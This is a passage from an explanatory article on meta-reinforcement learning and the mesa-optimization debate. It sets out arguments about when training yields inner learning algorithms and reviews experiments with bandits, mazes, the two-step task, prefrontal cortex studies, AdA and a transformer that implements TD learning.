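Mikulik accepted the reasoning but doubted that f could be learning. He used "learning" to mean making a lasting change. Such a change can only affect the next step, and by then the outer algorithm could already have made the same change in the weights. Hubinger offered language modelling as a counterexample, because predicting what a person will write next requires working out from the prompt what that person is trying to do. Mikulik agreed that a model learns from its prompt in the everyday sense, but said that a task can require this kind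 of learning without requiring an inner RL algorithm.

The timing argument therefore shows that the network must process its current input by itself, but not that it must also carry what it has learned from one step to the next, since weight updates might do that. Mikulik's own explanation was that gradient updates are a poor way to keep track of information within an episode. What an agent needs to know about a bandit may be simple, but small changes to the weights may not easily take the network from one state of knowledge to another. Activations, by contrast, can change in any way the network has learned to change them.

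A small calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose an agent in the variable corridor has no memory and only one weight, θ. It chooses the right-hand exit with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and after every run a policy-gradient method updates the weight, with 0.5 as the baseline for the reward r:

After going right: θ ← θ + α (r − 0.5)(1 − p)

After going left: θ ← θ − α (r − 0.5) p

The agent starts at θ = 0, goes right and earns nothing. If the learning rate α is 0.1, its chance of going left on the next run rises from 0.5 to 0.506. If α is 20, the chance rises to 0.993, and the agent earns nearly as much in the rest of the episode as a network with memory would. But after nine rewarded runs to the left, its chance of going left is 0.996. If the next episode puts the reward on the right, each failure moves θ by only about 0.05, because the gradient is tiny when the policy almost always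 picks the same exit. The agent therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of failing all ten runs. A network with memory could start each episode afresh and switch after one failure.

A different outer algorithm would cope better with this corridor. For example, a Q-learner with a learning rate of 1, which just stores the last reward from each exit, could handle it reasonably well. In a large network, however, the same weights also hold the agent's other skills, and changing them enough to relearn the exit in one step would tend to damage those skills. Whether the outer algorithm is too slow therefore depends on the algorithm and the network.

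Another commenter, the writer gwern, thought Demski's puzzle had an easy answer, because a narrow algorithm can be far more efficient than a general one. His example was Dactyl, OpenAI's robot hand for turning a cube. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, trained Dactyl's recurrent network so that it could adapt to many possible hands from very few samples. He guessed that the network adapted to each hand several orders of magnitude faster than PPO could train a network directly on that hand. The network would be useless for the video game Dota 2, where PPO would still work.

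On this account the inner learner differs from the outer one, so building it is not redundant. But gwern's point also weakens the case for a general-purpose inner algorithm. If an inner learner is useful because it closely fits the training tasks, there is little reason to expect it to resemble Q-learning or to work on other tasks.

### Storing a procedure instead of the answers

The most disputed premise is that an adaptive procedure is easier to find or store than an answer for every task. Hubinger and colleagues defended a version of it for networks that search. They measured optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Suppose training can apply P bits in total, and there are N tasks, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can spend f(x) bits on building a network that applies x bits of its own to whatever task it meets,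 and divide the rest among the tasks. Each task then receives

(P − f(x))/N + x

The model assumes that training picks the x that makes this total largest. Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x². With one task, the best x is 0.05, so nearly all the effort goes into tuning the policy directly. With 200 tasks, direct tuning can give each task only 5 bits, while putting all the effort into the inner procedure gives each task 10.

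Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most important is that the tasks have nothing in common. If tuning a network for one maze also helps it in the next, the training does not have to be split N ways, and the advantage of an inner procedure shrinks.

Their other reason was compression. A list of the turns through a maze grows with the maze, but a program that can search any maze stays the same length. If training favours policies with short descriptions, it might produce a general maze-solver even when the only training example is a single long maze. Search has no such advantage in a game like tic-tac-toe, because a few simple rules are enough for perfect play.

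Several conditions make an inner learner less likely. A penalty on running time favours heuristics that training has worked out in advance, as does the common practice of spending much more computation on training a network than on running it. Memory makes an inner learner easier to implement, because the network can store intermediate results and spread its computation over several steps. But gradient descent must also be able to reach the inner learner through small improvements, and a partly formed search algorithm may earn no more reward than having none.

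The trade-off between length and running time led Hubinger and colleagues to conjecture that the smallest circuit able to solve a problem cannot be a mesa-optimizer. A circuit here is a fixed arrangement of simple logical operations with no loops, so its size limits how much it can compute. Demski had assumed that a minimal circuit would memorise the results of a search instead of performing one. Vanessa Kosoy disagreed, because a circuit can simulate a program without being much larger than the number of steps the program takes. Demski then worked out that a table of answers grows exponentially with the length of the input, which makes it roughly the same size as a circuit for a search that takes exponential time. With 20-bit inputs, the table needs 1,048,576 entries, while a search that took 400 steps could fit in a far smaller circuit.

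Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) raises another objection to the compression argument, which is that the usual measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest program that does the job, ignores how long the program runs. The shortest sorting program may be bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order. Human programmers prefer short programs because short programs save them time. Gradient descent instead adjusts a computation of fixed size, which might have 50 serial steps and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Search uses steps and memory that could go into a better direct policy, so a collection of heuristics may perform better.

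John Wentworth, whose version of the compression argument Vendrov had quoted, replied that Vendrov was treating search as brute force. Wentworth uses "search" to mean a process that takes any problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. He argued that good search processes spend little time listing possible actions, and that people, for example, solve problems mostly by thinking about subproblems and analogies. Vendrov agreed about people but did not want to call what they do search, so the two disagree partly about what the word means.

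Another commenter argued that simple behaviours occupy more of the space of possible weights, so gradient descent is more likely to find them. Vendrov answered that gradient descent seems to favour functions that are small by a mathematical measure, and that such functions need not have short descriptions.

Vendrov allowed that training might still favour feedback control, the thermostat-like kind of optimization, and search in randomised mazes, where there are few shortcuts to exploit. His objection is therefore much weaker against inner learning than against inner planning. Correcting a running estimate after a reward takes a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition, which fits easily within a fixed amount of computation. The storage argument is also stronger for learning, since four counts can replace a table of every possible bandit history. A network that keeps these counts can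 choose its next action with a crude rule and no planning.

### How many tasks it takes

Kirsch and colleagues tested the storage premise directly in 2022 by varying the number of training tasks they made from their scrambled digits. They gave one type of network a single image at a time, with no examples from the task, so that it had to store its answers in its weights. The number of tasks it could handle grew only in proportion to its size. A transformer that saw a sequence of labelled examples could handle a seemingly unlimited number of tasks, once it was large enough and had trained on enough of them.

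Performance depended more on the size of a network's working memory than on its number of weights. Different types of network with similar amounts of working memory performed similarly, even when their weight counts differed greatly. After 99 labelled examples of the digits, the transformer classified the next one correctly 74 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a standard recurrent network, which has a smaller working memory.

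The general solution was also hard to reach. In one run the transformer barely improved for about 35,000 training steps, then improved sharply. Adding tasks lengthened this plateau, so in runs of 50,000 steps general learning appeared only when there were enough tasks but not too many. The plateau disappeared when the researchers gave part of each training batch the same labelling. The network could memorise this labelling first, which seems to have helped it find a general method.

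In their Markov-chain experiments, Gibson and colleagues found that how easy a solution is to find and how easy it is to store set separate thresholds. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains never developed the counting circuit. Those trained on between about 94 and 7,000 chains learned to count, but switched to identifying the chain after enough further training. Above about 7,000 chains, networks kept counting. The researchers attribute this upper threshold to the network's inability to store so many chains reliably in its weights.

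The lower threshold depends on which circuit predicts better early in training. That circuit gains more influence over the output, and with it a larger share of each weight update, so it can win out even if the other would eventually have predicted better. When the researchers slowed the growth of the counting circuit, the threshold roughly doubled. When they gave the network the identity of the chain, the threshold rose tenfold, which supports the premise that the agent must not be able to observe its task. Close to 94 chains, some networks soon learned to count, while others that differed only in their random starting weights still had not after 50,000 steps.

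Wurgaft and colleagues also saw a clear boundary between memorising and generalising in all three of their prediction problems. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) derives such a boundary mathematically for a simplified network. The model's error on new prompts falls steadily when it has many training prompts, but rises when it has few, even as its error on those few falls almost to zero.

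These networks all make predictions but never act. *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) comes closer to reinforcement learning, because it studies world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. Its analysis finds that more environments, and simpler ones, favour learning an environment over recognising it. Similarly, TD learning in context does not appear when the training tasks vary too little. Learning and recognising an environment both need a long context. The bound on their error shrinks with the square root of the context's length, so halving the bound takes a context four times as long.

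Greater variety also has a drawback for RL agents whose weights keep changing. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) trained agents on a series of task distributions. Agents with more varied training started on each new distribution close to the level they had reached on the last one, even when the structure of the best policy had changed. But with too much variety, their success on new tasks levelled off, while they kept improving at old tasks they no longer practised. The strong starts may come from an inner learner or from skills that apply immediately to new tasks. Either way, more diversity made the outer algorithm worse at adapting, which leaves more adaptation for an inner learner to do.

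### One fixed task

The argument has nothing to work with when the task is always the same and the agent can see the full state. The corridor shows how the benefit of memory depends on the premises:

| Rewarded exit | Runs per episode | Best expected reward without memory | Best expected reward with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the right-hand one | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Varies, with a visible sign pointing to it | 10 | 10 | 10 |
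| Varies, with no sign | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Varies, with no sign | 10 | 5 | 9.5 |

In the first row, the outer algorithm can learn once that the exit is on the right and store this in the weights, and an agent's memory cannot improve on that. Demski asks why training would not just get the values right, and in this case it would. If the experimenter then freezes the weights and moves the reward to the left, the agent will probably keep going right and earn nothing.

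In Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), Lee Sharkey argues that such cases are rarer than they look. He lists four ingredients for an inner RL algorithm: observations that correlate with reward, observations that correlate with the agent's past actions, persistent memory, and a distribution of tasks. Sharkey thinks ordinary RL training usually supplies all of them. Even a network without internal memory can store information in its surroundings, though this is harder to learn. A single maze counts as a distribution of tasks if the starting position is random, if the network's hidden state starts at random values, or if random choices can bring the agent to the same place by different routes. He concludes that inner RL is "pretty much inevitable in most interesting settings".

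Sharkey admits that the point about single mazes is somewhat pedantic, and it does not rescue the argument. In a fully observed maze with a fixed exit, the best move from each position is the same wherever the agent started and however it got there, so its history contains nothing useful even though the situations vary. Memory does help if the agent sees only its immediate surroundings and two junctions look alike, but the agent is then using it to keep track of its position in a known maze, not to learn from reward. As Sharkey says, his argument does not clearly distinguish an inner RL algorithm from an agent that merely adapts during a task. His conclusion is plausible if "inner RL" covers both, and much less so if it means learning something new from rewards.

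Training on a fixed maze could still produce an inner planner if the compression argument is right, because a search procedure might be shorter than a list of turns. The network would then run an optimal control algorithm without learning anything as it acts.

### From learning to reinforcement learning

Even when all five premises hold, the learning inside the network may not depend on reward. Suppose a buzzer sounds whenever an agent in the variable corridor leaves by the wrong exit. The task is still hidden at the start of each episode, and history still matters, but a network with memory can earn nine and a half rewards by switching exits after the buzzer, while ignoring its reward input. Sharkey's first ingredient allows this because it requires only observations that correlate with reward. An experimenter could detect it by removing the reward input, as Wang and colleagues did with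 their bandits, and finding that performance did not fall.

Some answers to Demski's puzzle support the bolder conclusion more than others. Sparse reward is a reason to expect an inner algorithm with its own reward function. Hubinger's timing argument and Mikulik's point about tracking information are reasons to expect only that the network will adapt somehow, which it could do by counting, following a switching rule or using Bayesian inference.

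The extra premise is more plausible for some tasks than for others. In a bandit, each reward follows directly from the last pull, so a network has little need for value estimates that pass information back through a chain of states. Such estimates would be more useful in large mazes whose layout changes between episodes and whose reward comes many steps after the decisions that led to it. A fixed switching rule would do badly there, and a network would need to connect the reward with earlier choices. It could do that with TD learning, but it could also remember the route that worked or build a map and use it to plan.

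Sharkey expects planning to emerge as such agents grow. His main reason is a formula he takes from Ortega and colleagues, in which ψ stands for the unknown task and h for the history so far:

P(a | h) = ∫ P(a | ψ, h) P(ψ | h) dψ

The formula averages the best action for each possible task, weighted by how likely that task is. Sharkey suggests that a network might approximate it by taking a few likely tasks, working out the consequences of different actions in each, and choosing the action that does best overall, which would resemble planning. He concedes that a network could instead learn heuristics that approximate the whole average at once. The formula also has a problem, because averaging this way gives Thompson sampling, whereas training on reward pushes a network towards the Bayes-optimal policy. That policy takes future consequences into account, so Sharkey's argument could be restated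 for it. But a network could still learn the policy's choices without doing the planning that defines them.

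## Recurrent networks that adapt to new tasks with fixed weights

Researchers first tested these expectations on bandits, for which good hand-designed algorithms already existed. Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network of 48 units on 20,000 two-armed bandits, with 100 pulls on each. They drew each bandit's two payoff probabilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Then they froze the weights and ran the network on 300 new bandits.

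They compared it with Thompson sampling and two other algorithms. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each arm's average reward, with larger bonuses for rarely pulled arms, and pulls the arm with the highest total. The Gittins index gives each arm a score that depends only on that arm's record. In an endless bandit with discounted rewards, always pulling the arm with the highest score is Bayes-optimal. The network lost less reward to bad pulls than Thompson sampling and UCB did, but more than the Gittins index. This result averages the best five of 100 training configurations, so it shows what the method can achieve rather than how a typical run performs.

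Duan and colleagues used a network of 256 units on harder bandits, with up to 50 arms and 500 pulls. The table gives the average total reward in four of their nine settings.

| Arms | Pulls | Random choice | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
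| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network could slightly beat the Gittins index on short bandit problems because the index is optimal only for endless ones, and the researchers had to approximate it. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network fell well behind. To find out why, they trained the same kind of network to imitate the index's choices, and it then did as well as the index. The network could therefore run a better algorithm than the one reinforcement learning had found, so the weak point was the outer reinforcement learning algorithm that trained it.

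### From bandits to mazes

In a bandit, an action doesn't affect what the agent can do next. To test problems where it does, Duan and colleagues generated random MDPs with ten states and five actions, in which each run lasted ten steps. Over ten runs, the network collected an average reward of 156.2, against 150.2 for the best hand-designed method. Over 100 runs, it collected 1,913.7, less than the 1,973.9 collected by the best hand-designed method, an optimistic version of Thompson sampling.

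The researchers think the network does well in short trials because it stops exploring sooner than the hand-designed methods. Ten runs give an agent 100 steps to learn about 50 state-action pairs, an average of two visits each. That is too few to estimate the whole MDP, but the hand-designed methods keep exploring as if they had more steps.

They also trained an agent to find a target in small mazes that it saw only through first-person images, with two attempts at each maze. In new mazes of the same size, it took 52.4 steps on average to reach the target on the first attempt and 39.1 on the second, so it was using what it had learned. It sometimes forgot where the target was and explored again. These figures come from the best training run, and performance varied greatly with the network's random starting weights.

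Wang and colleagues describe a similar result from a maze with a fixed layout, where the goal moved between episodes. A trained recurrent agent took about 100 steps to find the goal the first time and about 30 on later visits. A network without memory did not get faster.

### Learning what the tasks have in common

Duan and colleagues used bandits and MDPs with little structure to exploit. Wang and colleagues were more interested in tasks that share a pattern, because a learned algorithm can use that pattern and a general-purpose one does not.

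One of their bandits had eleven arms. Among the first ten, nine gave a reward of 1 and one gave 5, and the good arm changed from episode to episode. The eleventh arm never gave more than 1, but its reward identified the good arm. A reward of 0.2, for instance, meant arm 2. Episodes lasted five pulls. An agent that searches through the ten arms until it finds the good one can expect a total of 11. An agent that starts with the eleventh arm can expect 0.55 from that pull and 5 from each of the other four, for a total of 20.55. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first and then the good arm. Thompson sampling searched through the first ten arms, even with the correct prior, because it only pulls arms that might have the highest reward, and the eleventh never does.

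In another experiment the payoffs changed during the episode, quickly in some episodes and slowly in others. An agent should give more weight to recent rewards when payoffs change quickly. The researchers fitted the update rule V ← V + α(r − V) to the network's choices and found that the learning rate α was higher in the fast-changing episodes. The network had learned to adjust its learning rate, and it earned more reward than the same rule with the best fixed rate. But the fit improved further when they allowed for occasional choices unrelated to the estimated values, so they concluded that the network was not running exactly this rule.

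They also adapted a 1949 experiment in which the psychologist Harry Harlow repeatedly offered monkeys a choice between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. After practising with many pairs, the monkeys needed only one trial to learn which object to choose. The network was trained on pairs of photographs and tested on new ones. It too chose correctly from the second trial on, whether or not its first guess was right. But training often failed to reach this level. With the best settings, 43 per cent of runs reached top performance with one network design and 26 per cent with a simpler one.

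### The two-step task

None of these results shows whether a network plans. Neuroscientists have a standard test for this, the two-step task, which distinguishes model-free from model-based behaviour in people and animals. In the version Wang and colleagues used, each trial begins with a choice between two actions, A and B. Action A leads to state X with probability 0.75 and to state Y with probability 0.25, and B does the reverse. One state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Which state is better varies between episodes.

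Suppose an agent chooses A, ends up in the less likely state, Y, and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner credits the reward to A and is more likely to choose A again. A model-based learner uses the fact that B usually leads to Y, and switches to B. The test therefore measures how often an agent repeats its first choice after each combination of transition and reward.

The network showed the model-based pattern, although a model-free actor-critic algorithm had trained it. Wang and colleagues doubted that it was planning, because an agent can make the same choices more easily, without working out where each action leads. It only has to keep estimating which state is good and have the habits of choosing A when that state is X and B when it is Y. A reward in Y moves the estimate from even odds to nine to one in favour of Y, and the agent switches to B.

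*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang and Kurth-Nelson, 2018), from the same DeepMind group, returned to the task and also used the network's value estimates to calculate its prediction error at each step. The errors of a model-based algorithm accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the network's errors, and those of a model-free algorithm for almost none. The paper presented this as model-based behaviour arising from model-free training, but its supplement acknowledged that the agent with two habits and a running guess fitted the network's choices about as well as a planner did.

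The researchers designed a task that habits could not solve, with 32 states connected in a fixed way. In each episode, they shuffled the rewards among the states and showed the network the new arrangement. The network then had five steps to "ponder" before making five moves. There were more than a billion possible arrangements, far more than the network could have seen in training, yet it came close to the best possible score on new ones. It did better than an agent that always took the shortest path to the largest reward. Its prediction of the coming reward also became more accurate with each step of pondering.

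This is much better evidence for planning than the two-step task. It is also more a case of optimal control than of reinforcement learning, because the network already knew how the states were connected and could see the rewards. The researchers call the procedure a "sophisticated but idiosyncratic planning algorithm" but don't identify its steps.

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, re-examined what such a network does in the two-step task. They trained an agent on the task and plotted how much each outcome changed its preference between the two actions, given how strong the preference already was. Different algorithms produce different patterns in this plot. In a simpler task, for example, a model-free learner changes its preference most when an action it dislikes turns out well, because the prediction error is large,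 whereas a confident Bayesian agent hardly changes its preference.

The trained agent's plot resembled that of a Bayesian agent that keeps a single running belief, not that of a model-based reinforcement learner. The match was not exact, because the agent's earlier history slightly distorted its updates. Before training finished, its behaviour did not fit any known model. The results confirmed the 2016 suspicion, at least for this agent, that what looked like planning was inference about a hidden state.

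### A second learner in the prefrontal cortex

Wang and Kurth-Nelson were mainly trying to explain the brain. Short bursts of dopamine, a chemical messenger, behave much like the error in TD learning, rising when a reward is better than expected. In the standard theory, these bursts strengthen or weaken synapses, the connections between neurons, so that rewarded actions become more likely. But neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also track recent actions, rewards and values, as if running a reinforcement learning algorithm of their own, and it was unclear why the brain would need two.

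They propose that the prefrontal cortex and the regions it connects with form a recurrent network that dopamine trains. Dopamine slowly adjusts the network's synapses over many related tasks, and the network's activity comes to carry out a faster learning algorithm. In this account, dopamine acts as the outer algorithm and prefrontal activity as the inner one.

To support the theory, the researchers compared trained networks with published results from people and animals. One experiment had shown that people learn faster when payoffs change quickly. The network did the same with frozen weights, at learning rates thousands of times higher than the 0.00005 the outer algorithm had used to train it. About 37 per cent of its units tracked how changeable the payoffs were. When the researchers suppressed the two units that tracked this most closely, the network learned more slowly, which is direct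 evidence that it used the information.

Such comparisons show only that the theory could be true. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (2023), Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues tested part of it in mice. The mice licked left or right for water, and the better side switched every 60 to 80 trials. Over weeks of training, they became better at following the switches. In the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, the researchers used light to block an enzyme that synapses need in order to strengthen.

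Mice given this treatment throughout training learned the task more slowly. In mice that had already learned the task, the treatment made no detectable difference, so they could follow the switches without this kind of synaptic change. But when the researchers briefly silenced the region's activity, expert mice largely stopped using past rewards to choose. These results match the theory's prediction that slow learning depends on synaptic change and fast learning on activity. But the treatment leaves some other kinds of synaptic change intact, and the researchers did not interfere with dopamine, so the experiment does not show what trains the network.

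*Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* reports that activity in another prefrontal region reorganises as animals acquire a new learning strategy. This finding also fits the theory, but the study did not examine synapses.

The role of dopamine is more doubtful. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (2024), animals inferred from the location of recent rewards which option was currently better, but artificially changing their dopamine activity did not produce these changes of belief. This result counts against Wang and Kurth-Nelson's suggestion that dopamine might carry information about rewards to the fast learner. It does not refute their main theory, which also allows this information to arrive through the senses, for example as the taste of juice.

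The 2024 study also proposes a competing explanation for the slow learning. The cortex may learn to infer hidden states by predicting what the animal will observe, while reinforcement learning elsewhere in the brain attaches values and actions to those states. A model built this way reproduced the animals' behaviour. If this explanation is correct, the brain can learn quickly through changes in its activity, but it did not acquire that ability through reinforcement learning.

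### A discovery or a consequence of basic theory

According to Scholl's account of the 2020 interview, Botvinick thought a second learning algorithm would emerge whenever a system with memory was trained by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks. Scholl took the results as a fairly clear example of mesa-optimization and as tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce it.

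Wang and Kurth-Nelson state that the effect appears only when the network's inputs carry information about recent actions and rewards, a requirement missing from the three conditions. In the group's 2016 experiments, the researchers did not program the inner algorithm, but they deliberately gave the network this information, which such an algorithm needs.

Shah's reply draws on the theory of partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), which are MDPs where the agent can see only part of the state. A family of bandits can be treated as one large POMDP in which the hidden part of the state is the identity of the current bandit, so the best policy has to keep track of past rewards. Since reinforcement learning tends to find good policies, we should expect a trained network to do this, and seeing it happen should not change anyone's mind about mesa-optimizers.

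Duan and colleagues had made the same connection in their original paper. They wrote that their method in effect constructs a POMDP, and traced the idea to work on control theory from 1960. They presented their results as evidence that the method worked and did not describe them as surprising.

Shah also argued that the experiments gave almost no evidence about whether the network searched, because a network that had memorised what to do could also behave well on the training tasks.

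The two sides agreed on more than the exchange first suggested. Shah accepted that one could reasonably say the network had acquired a separate learning algorithm, and that the learning took place in its activations, but he objected to treating this as important new evidence. Hubinger agreed with him that the results were not new and did not reveal the network's internal structure. Scholl added a note to his post saying that both men disagreed with him, but he still found it hard to see how an agent could navigate new mazes so reliably without something that deserved to be called search. Shah replied that if "search" is that broad, any generally intelligent agent is a mesa-optimizer by definition, so no experiment can make the conclusion more likely.

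Scholl also argued that the human prefrontal cortex may be an example of the same process. If dopamine trains it as the theory claims, and if people search when they think, then this kind of training has produced search at least once. The argument depends on the theory, so the 2024 findings on dopamine weaken it.

Shah was right that theory predicts the need for memory, but theory does not guarantee that training will find a good way to use it. The experiments helped show what reinforcement learning can find in practice. More than half of the runs on the Harlow task fell short of top performance, and on the problem with 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network did clearly worse than an algorithm it was capable of running.

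### The Bayesian account

Gwern also replied to Nevan Wichers, who had suggested that a simple heuristic might explain the results. Sticking with whichever arm last gave a reward is a poor strategy in these bandits, and a network would need only one unit to remember the arm. The trained networks did better than that and had many units whose activity rose and fell with the evidence, which suggested to gwern that they were storing the statistics a Bayes-optimal policy needs.

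Ortega and colleagues had explained in 2019 why training should lead there. Suppose a network has to predict the next toss of a coin, and each training episode uses a new coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Among the episodes that begin with three heads, the fourth toss is also heads in four fifths, because coins that favour heads are over-represented. The network has the same input in all of these episodes, so the prediction that scores best on average is a 0.8 chance of heads, which is also the answer from Bayes' rule. The network can learn to give the Bayesian answer by matching the frequencies in its training, without containing anything that looks like Bayes' rule. When training is on reward instead of prediction, the same averaging favours the Bayes-optimal policy.

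Mikulik and colleagues used tasks simple enough for them to calculate or closely approximate the Bayes-optimal agent, and their trained networks came close to matching it. To compare the internal states of the two agents, they ran both on the same sequences and trained a small network to translate the states of one into the states of the other. The translated states were close to the real ones, and using them changed the outputs only slightly. They also show that a Bayes-optimal agent is a fixed point of training, which means that further training would not, on average, move it away.

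A successful translation shows that another network can read the right information from the network's activity, but it does not prove that the network uses that information. Wang and Kurth-Nelson's experiment goes further, because suppressing the units that tracked changeable payoffs also changed the learning rate.

Another of their observations fits the Bayesian account well. They trained one network on bandits whose two payoff probabilities always added up to 1, and another on bandits with unrelated probabilities. After 100 pulls, the first network's activity lay along a single curve, whichever bandit it was playing, while the second network's activity was more complicated. When the probabilities add up to 1, a win on the left and a loss on the right are equally good evidence for the left arm, so after 100 pulls one number can summarise everything the agent has learned. When the probabilities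 are unrelated, the agent needs to keep the evidence about the two arms separate.

### Outside the training distribution

A network that matches the optimal agent for one set of tasks can do worse on another. Wang and colleagues trained networks on several sets of two-armed bandits and tested each network on all of them. Networks trained on linked arms, whose reward probabilities add up to 1, did worse on unrelated arms than a network trained on unrelated arms. Suppose the left arm gives a reward with probability 0.6 and the right with probability 0.9. An agent that treats the arms as linked tries the left one and gets a reward about 60 per cent of the time. It then estimates that the right arm would give a reward only about 40 per cent of the time, so it has no reason to try it.

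On bandits with linked arms, a network trained on payoffs of 0.25 and 0.75 did about as well on the harder pair of 0.4 and 0.6 as networks trained on that pair. This is weaker evidence of generality than it seems, because the same policy is optimal for all the linked bandits. The agent should add up the evidence for each arm and pull the one that is ahead, whatever the gap between the payoffs.

The networks trained on 0.4 and 0.6 did relatively badly on the other linked bandits. This policy would have been optimal there too, so they cannot have learned it properly. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original problem may have been too hard to solve. If so, the poor results would come from a failure of training rather than from an optimal agent meeting unfamiliar tasks.

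Duan and colleagues trained their maze agent on five-by-five mazes and then tested it on nine-by-nine ones. It still reached the target about 97 per cent of the time. Its second run was at least as short as its first in 71 per cent of the large mazes, compared with 92 per cent of the small ones. They also gave it up to five runs in a maze, although it had never had more than two in training. In the small mazes, its path lengthened slightly after the second run, from 39 steps to between 43 and 44, and then stayed about the same. The agent retained what it had learned for longer than training had required, but it did not keep improving.

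### Larger agents

In 2023 DeepMind applied the same approach on a much larger scale with AdA, short for Adaptive Agent. AdA uses a transformer as its memory and trained on a vast range of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. Objects in this world can change or disappear when they touch, according to rules that vary between tasks. The agent often cannot see these rules and has to discover them by experimenting. During training, the system kept selecting tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent's current ability. With its weights frozen, AdA could solve many new tasks designed by people within a few attempts, about as quickly as human players.

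AdA shows that a network can adapt through its activations in tasks beyond bandits and small mazes. Its tasks combined familiar elements in new ways, so the result does not show that AdA could learn in a different kind of world.

*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that traces the path to AdA, still describes the inner algorithm of the earliest agents in terms of what the training rewards. It notes that the division into inner and outer stages is theoretical, since the agent is a single network.

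For small agents, researchers have gone beyond this by comparing a network with an optimal agent they can calculate or with a list of known algorithms. Neither comparison is easy for AdA, because nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal policy for its tasks, and its success in them could come from any of several procedures that the smaller experiments had to distinguish.

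## A transformer that learned to run temporal-difference learning

In a small enough network, researchers can read the inner algorithm from the weights. Wang, Blaser and colleagues trained a transformer with only 162 weights to predict how much reward would follow from a given state, in environments that differed from task to task (*Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). After training, the weights implemented TD learning, with one update in each layer.

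This network performs policy evaluation and does not choose actions. It receives a record of what happened while a fixed policy was acting and estimates the value of a state under that policy. The critic in an actor-critic method does the same job.

### The input and the attention layer

When an environment has too many states to list, a learner can describe each state by a short list of numbers, its features φ. It then estimates the state's value as w·φ, which means multiplying each feature by a coefficient and adding up the results. TD learning adjusts the list of coefficients, w, after each step:

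w ← w + α ( r + γ w·φ′ − w·φ ) φ

Here φ′ stands for the features of the next state, and the bracket contains the usual TD error. In the simplest case, each state has its own feature, which is 1 in that state and 0 in all others. With these one-hot features, w is a list of state values, and the rule is the same as the one for the corridor.

The network receives the record as a matrix. Each column describes one transition and contains the features of the state the agent left, the features of the state it reached (multiplied by γ), and the reward. One more column, the query, holds the features of the state whose value the network has to estimate, with zeros below them.

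An attention layer lets each column draw on the others. It computes a score for every pair of columns, then adds to each column a sum of the columns' contents, weighted by these scores. Standard attention first passes the scores through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. Wang, Blaser and colleagues used linear attention, a common simplification that omits this step:

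Z ← Z + (1/n) P Z M (Zᵀ Q Z)

Z is the input matrix and n is the number of transitions. The learned matrix Q determines the scores, and the learned matrix P determines which contents the layer passes on. M is a fixed mask that prevents the query column from influencing the other columns.

### One update per layer

The paper's first theorem gives values of P and Q for which each layer performs exactly one TD update. P is zero except for its bottom-right entry, so a layer changes only the bottom row of Z, which at first contains the rewards. In the simplest version, Q makes the score between transition i and column j equal to c φᵢ·(γφ′ⱼ − φⱼ), where c is a constant. If yⱼ is the bottom entry of column j, the layer computes

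yⱼ ← yⱼ + (c/n) Σᵢ yᵢ φᵢ·(γφ′ⱼ − φⱼ)

The matrix does not contain the coefficients w, but its bottom row changes as if it did. If w starts at zero and each layer adds (c/n) Σᵢ yᵢ φᵢ to it, then after every layer yⱼ equals rⱼ + γ w·φ′ⱼ − w·φⱼ, the TD error for transition j. This also holds at the start, when every state has an estimated value of zero and the TD errors are therefore the rewards. The query column has no reward or next state, so its bottom entry is −w·φ. The network reverses the sign and outputs w·φ.

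In the theorem's general form, layer l performs the update

w(l+1) = w(l) + (1/n) C Σ ( r + γ w(l)·φ′ − w(l)·φ ) φ

where the sum runs over all transitions in the record. The matrix C generalises the constant c, and allows a different step size for different combinations of features.

A record of two transitions shows how this works. State 0 leads to state 1 with no reward, and state 1 leads to the end of the run with a reward of 1. The features are one-hot, γ is 0.9, and C/n is 1. The query is for the value of state 0.

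| | State 0 to state 1 | State 1 to the end | Query: state 0 | Implied values of states 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | |
| Discounted next features | (0, 0.9) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | |
| Bottom row at the start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Bottom row after layer 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Bottom row after layer 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.9 and 1 |

At the start, the only TD error is at the second transition. The first layer uses it to correct the value of state 1, which creates an error of 0.9 at the first transition. The second layer uses that error to correct the value of state 0. All errors are now zero, so a third layer would change nothing. The error moves backward as it does in TD learning, but each step back takes another layer, whereas the agent in the corridor needed another trip.

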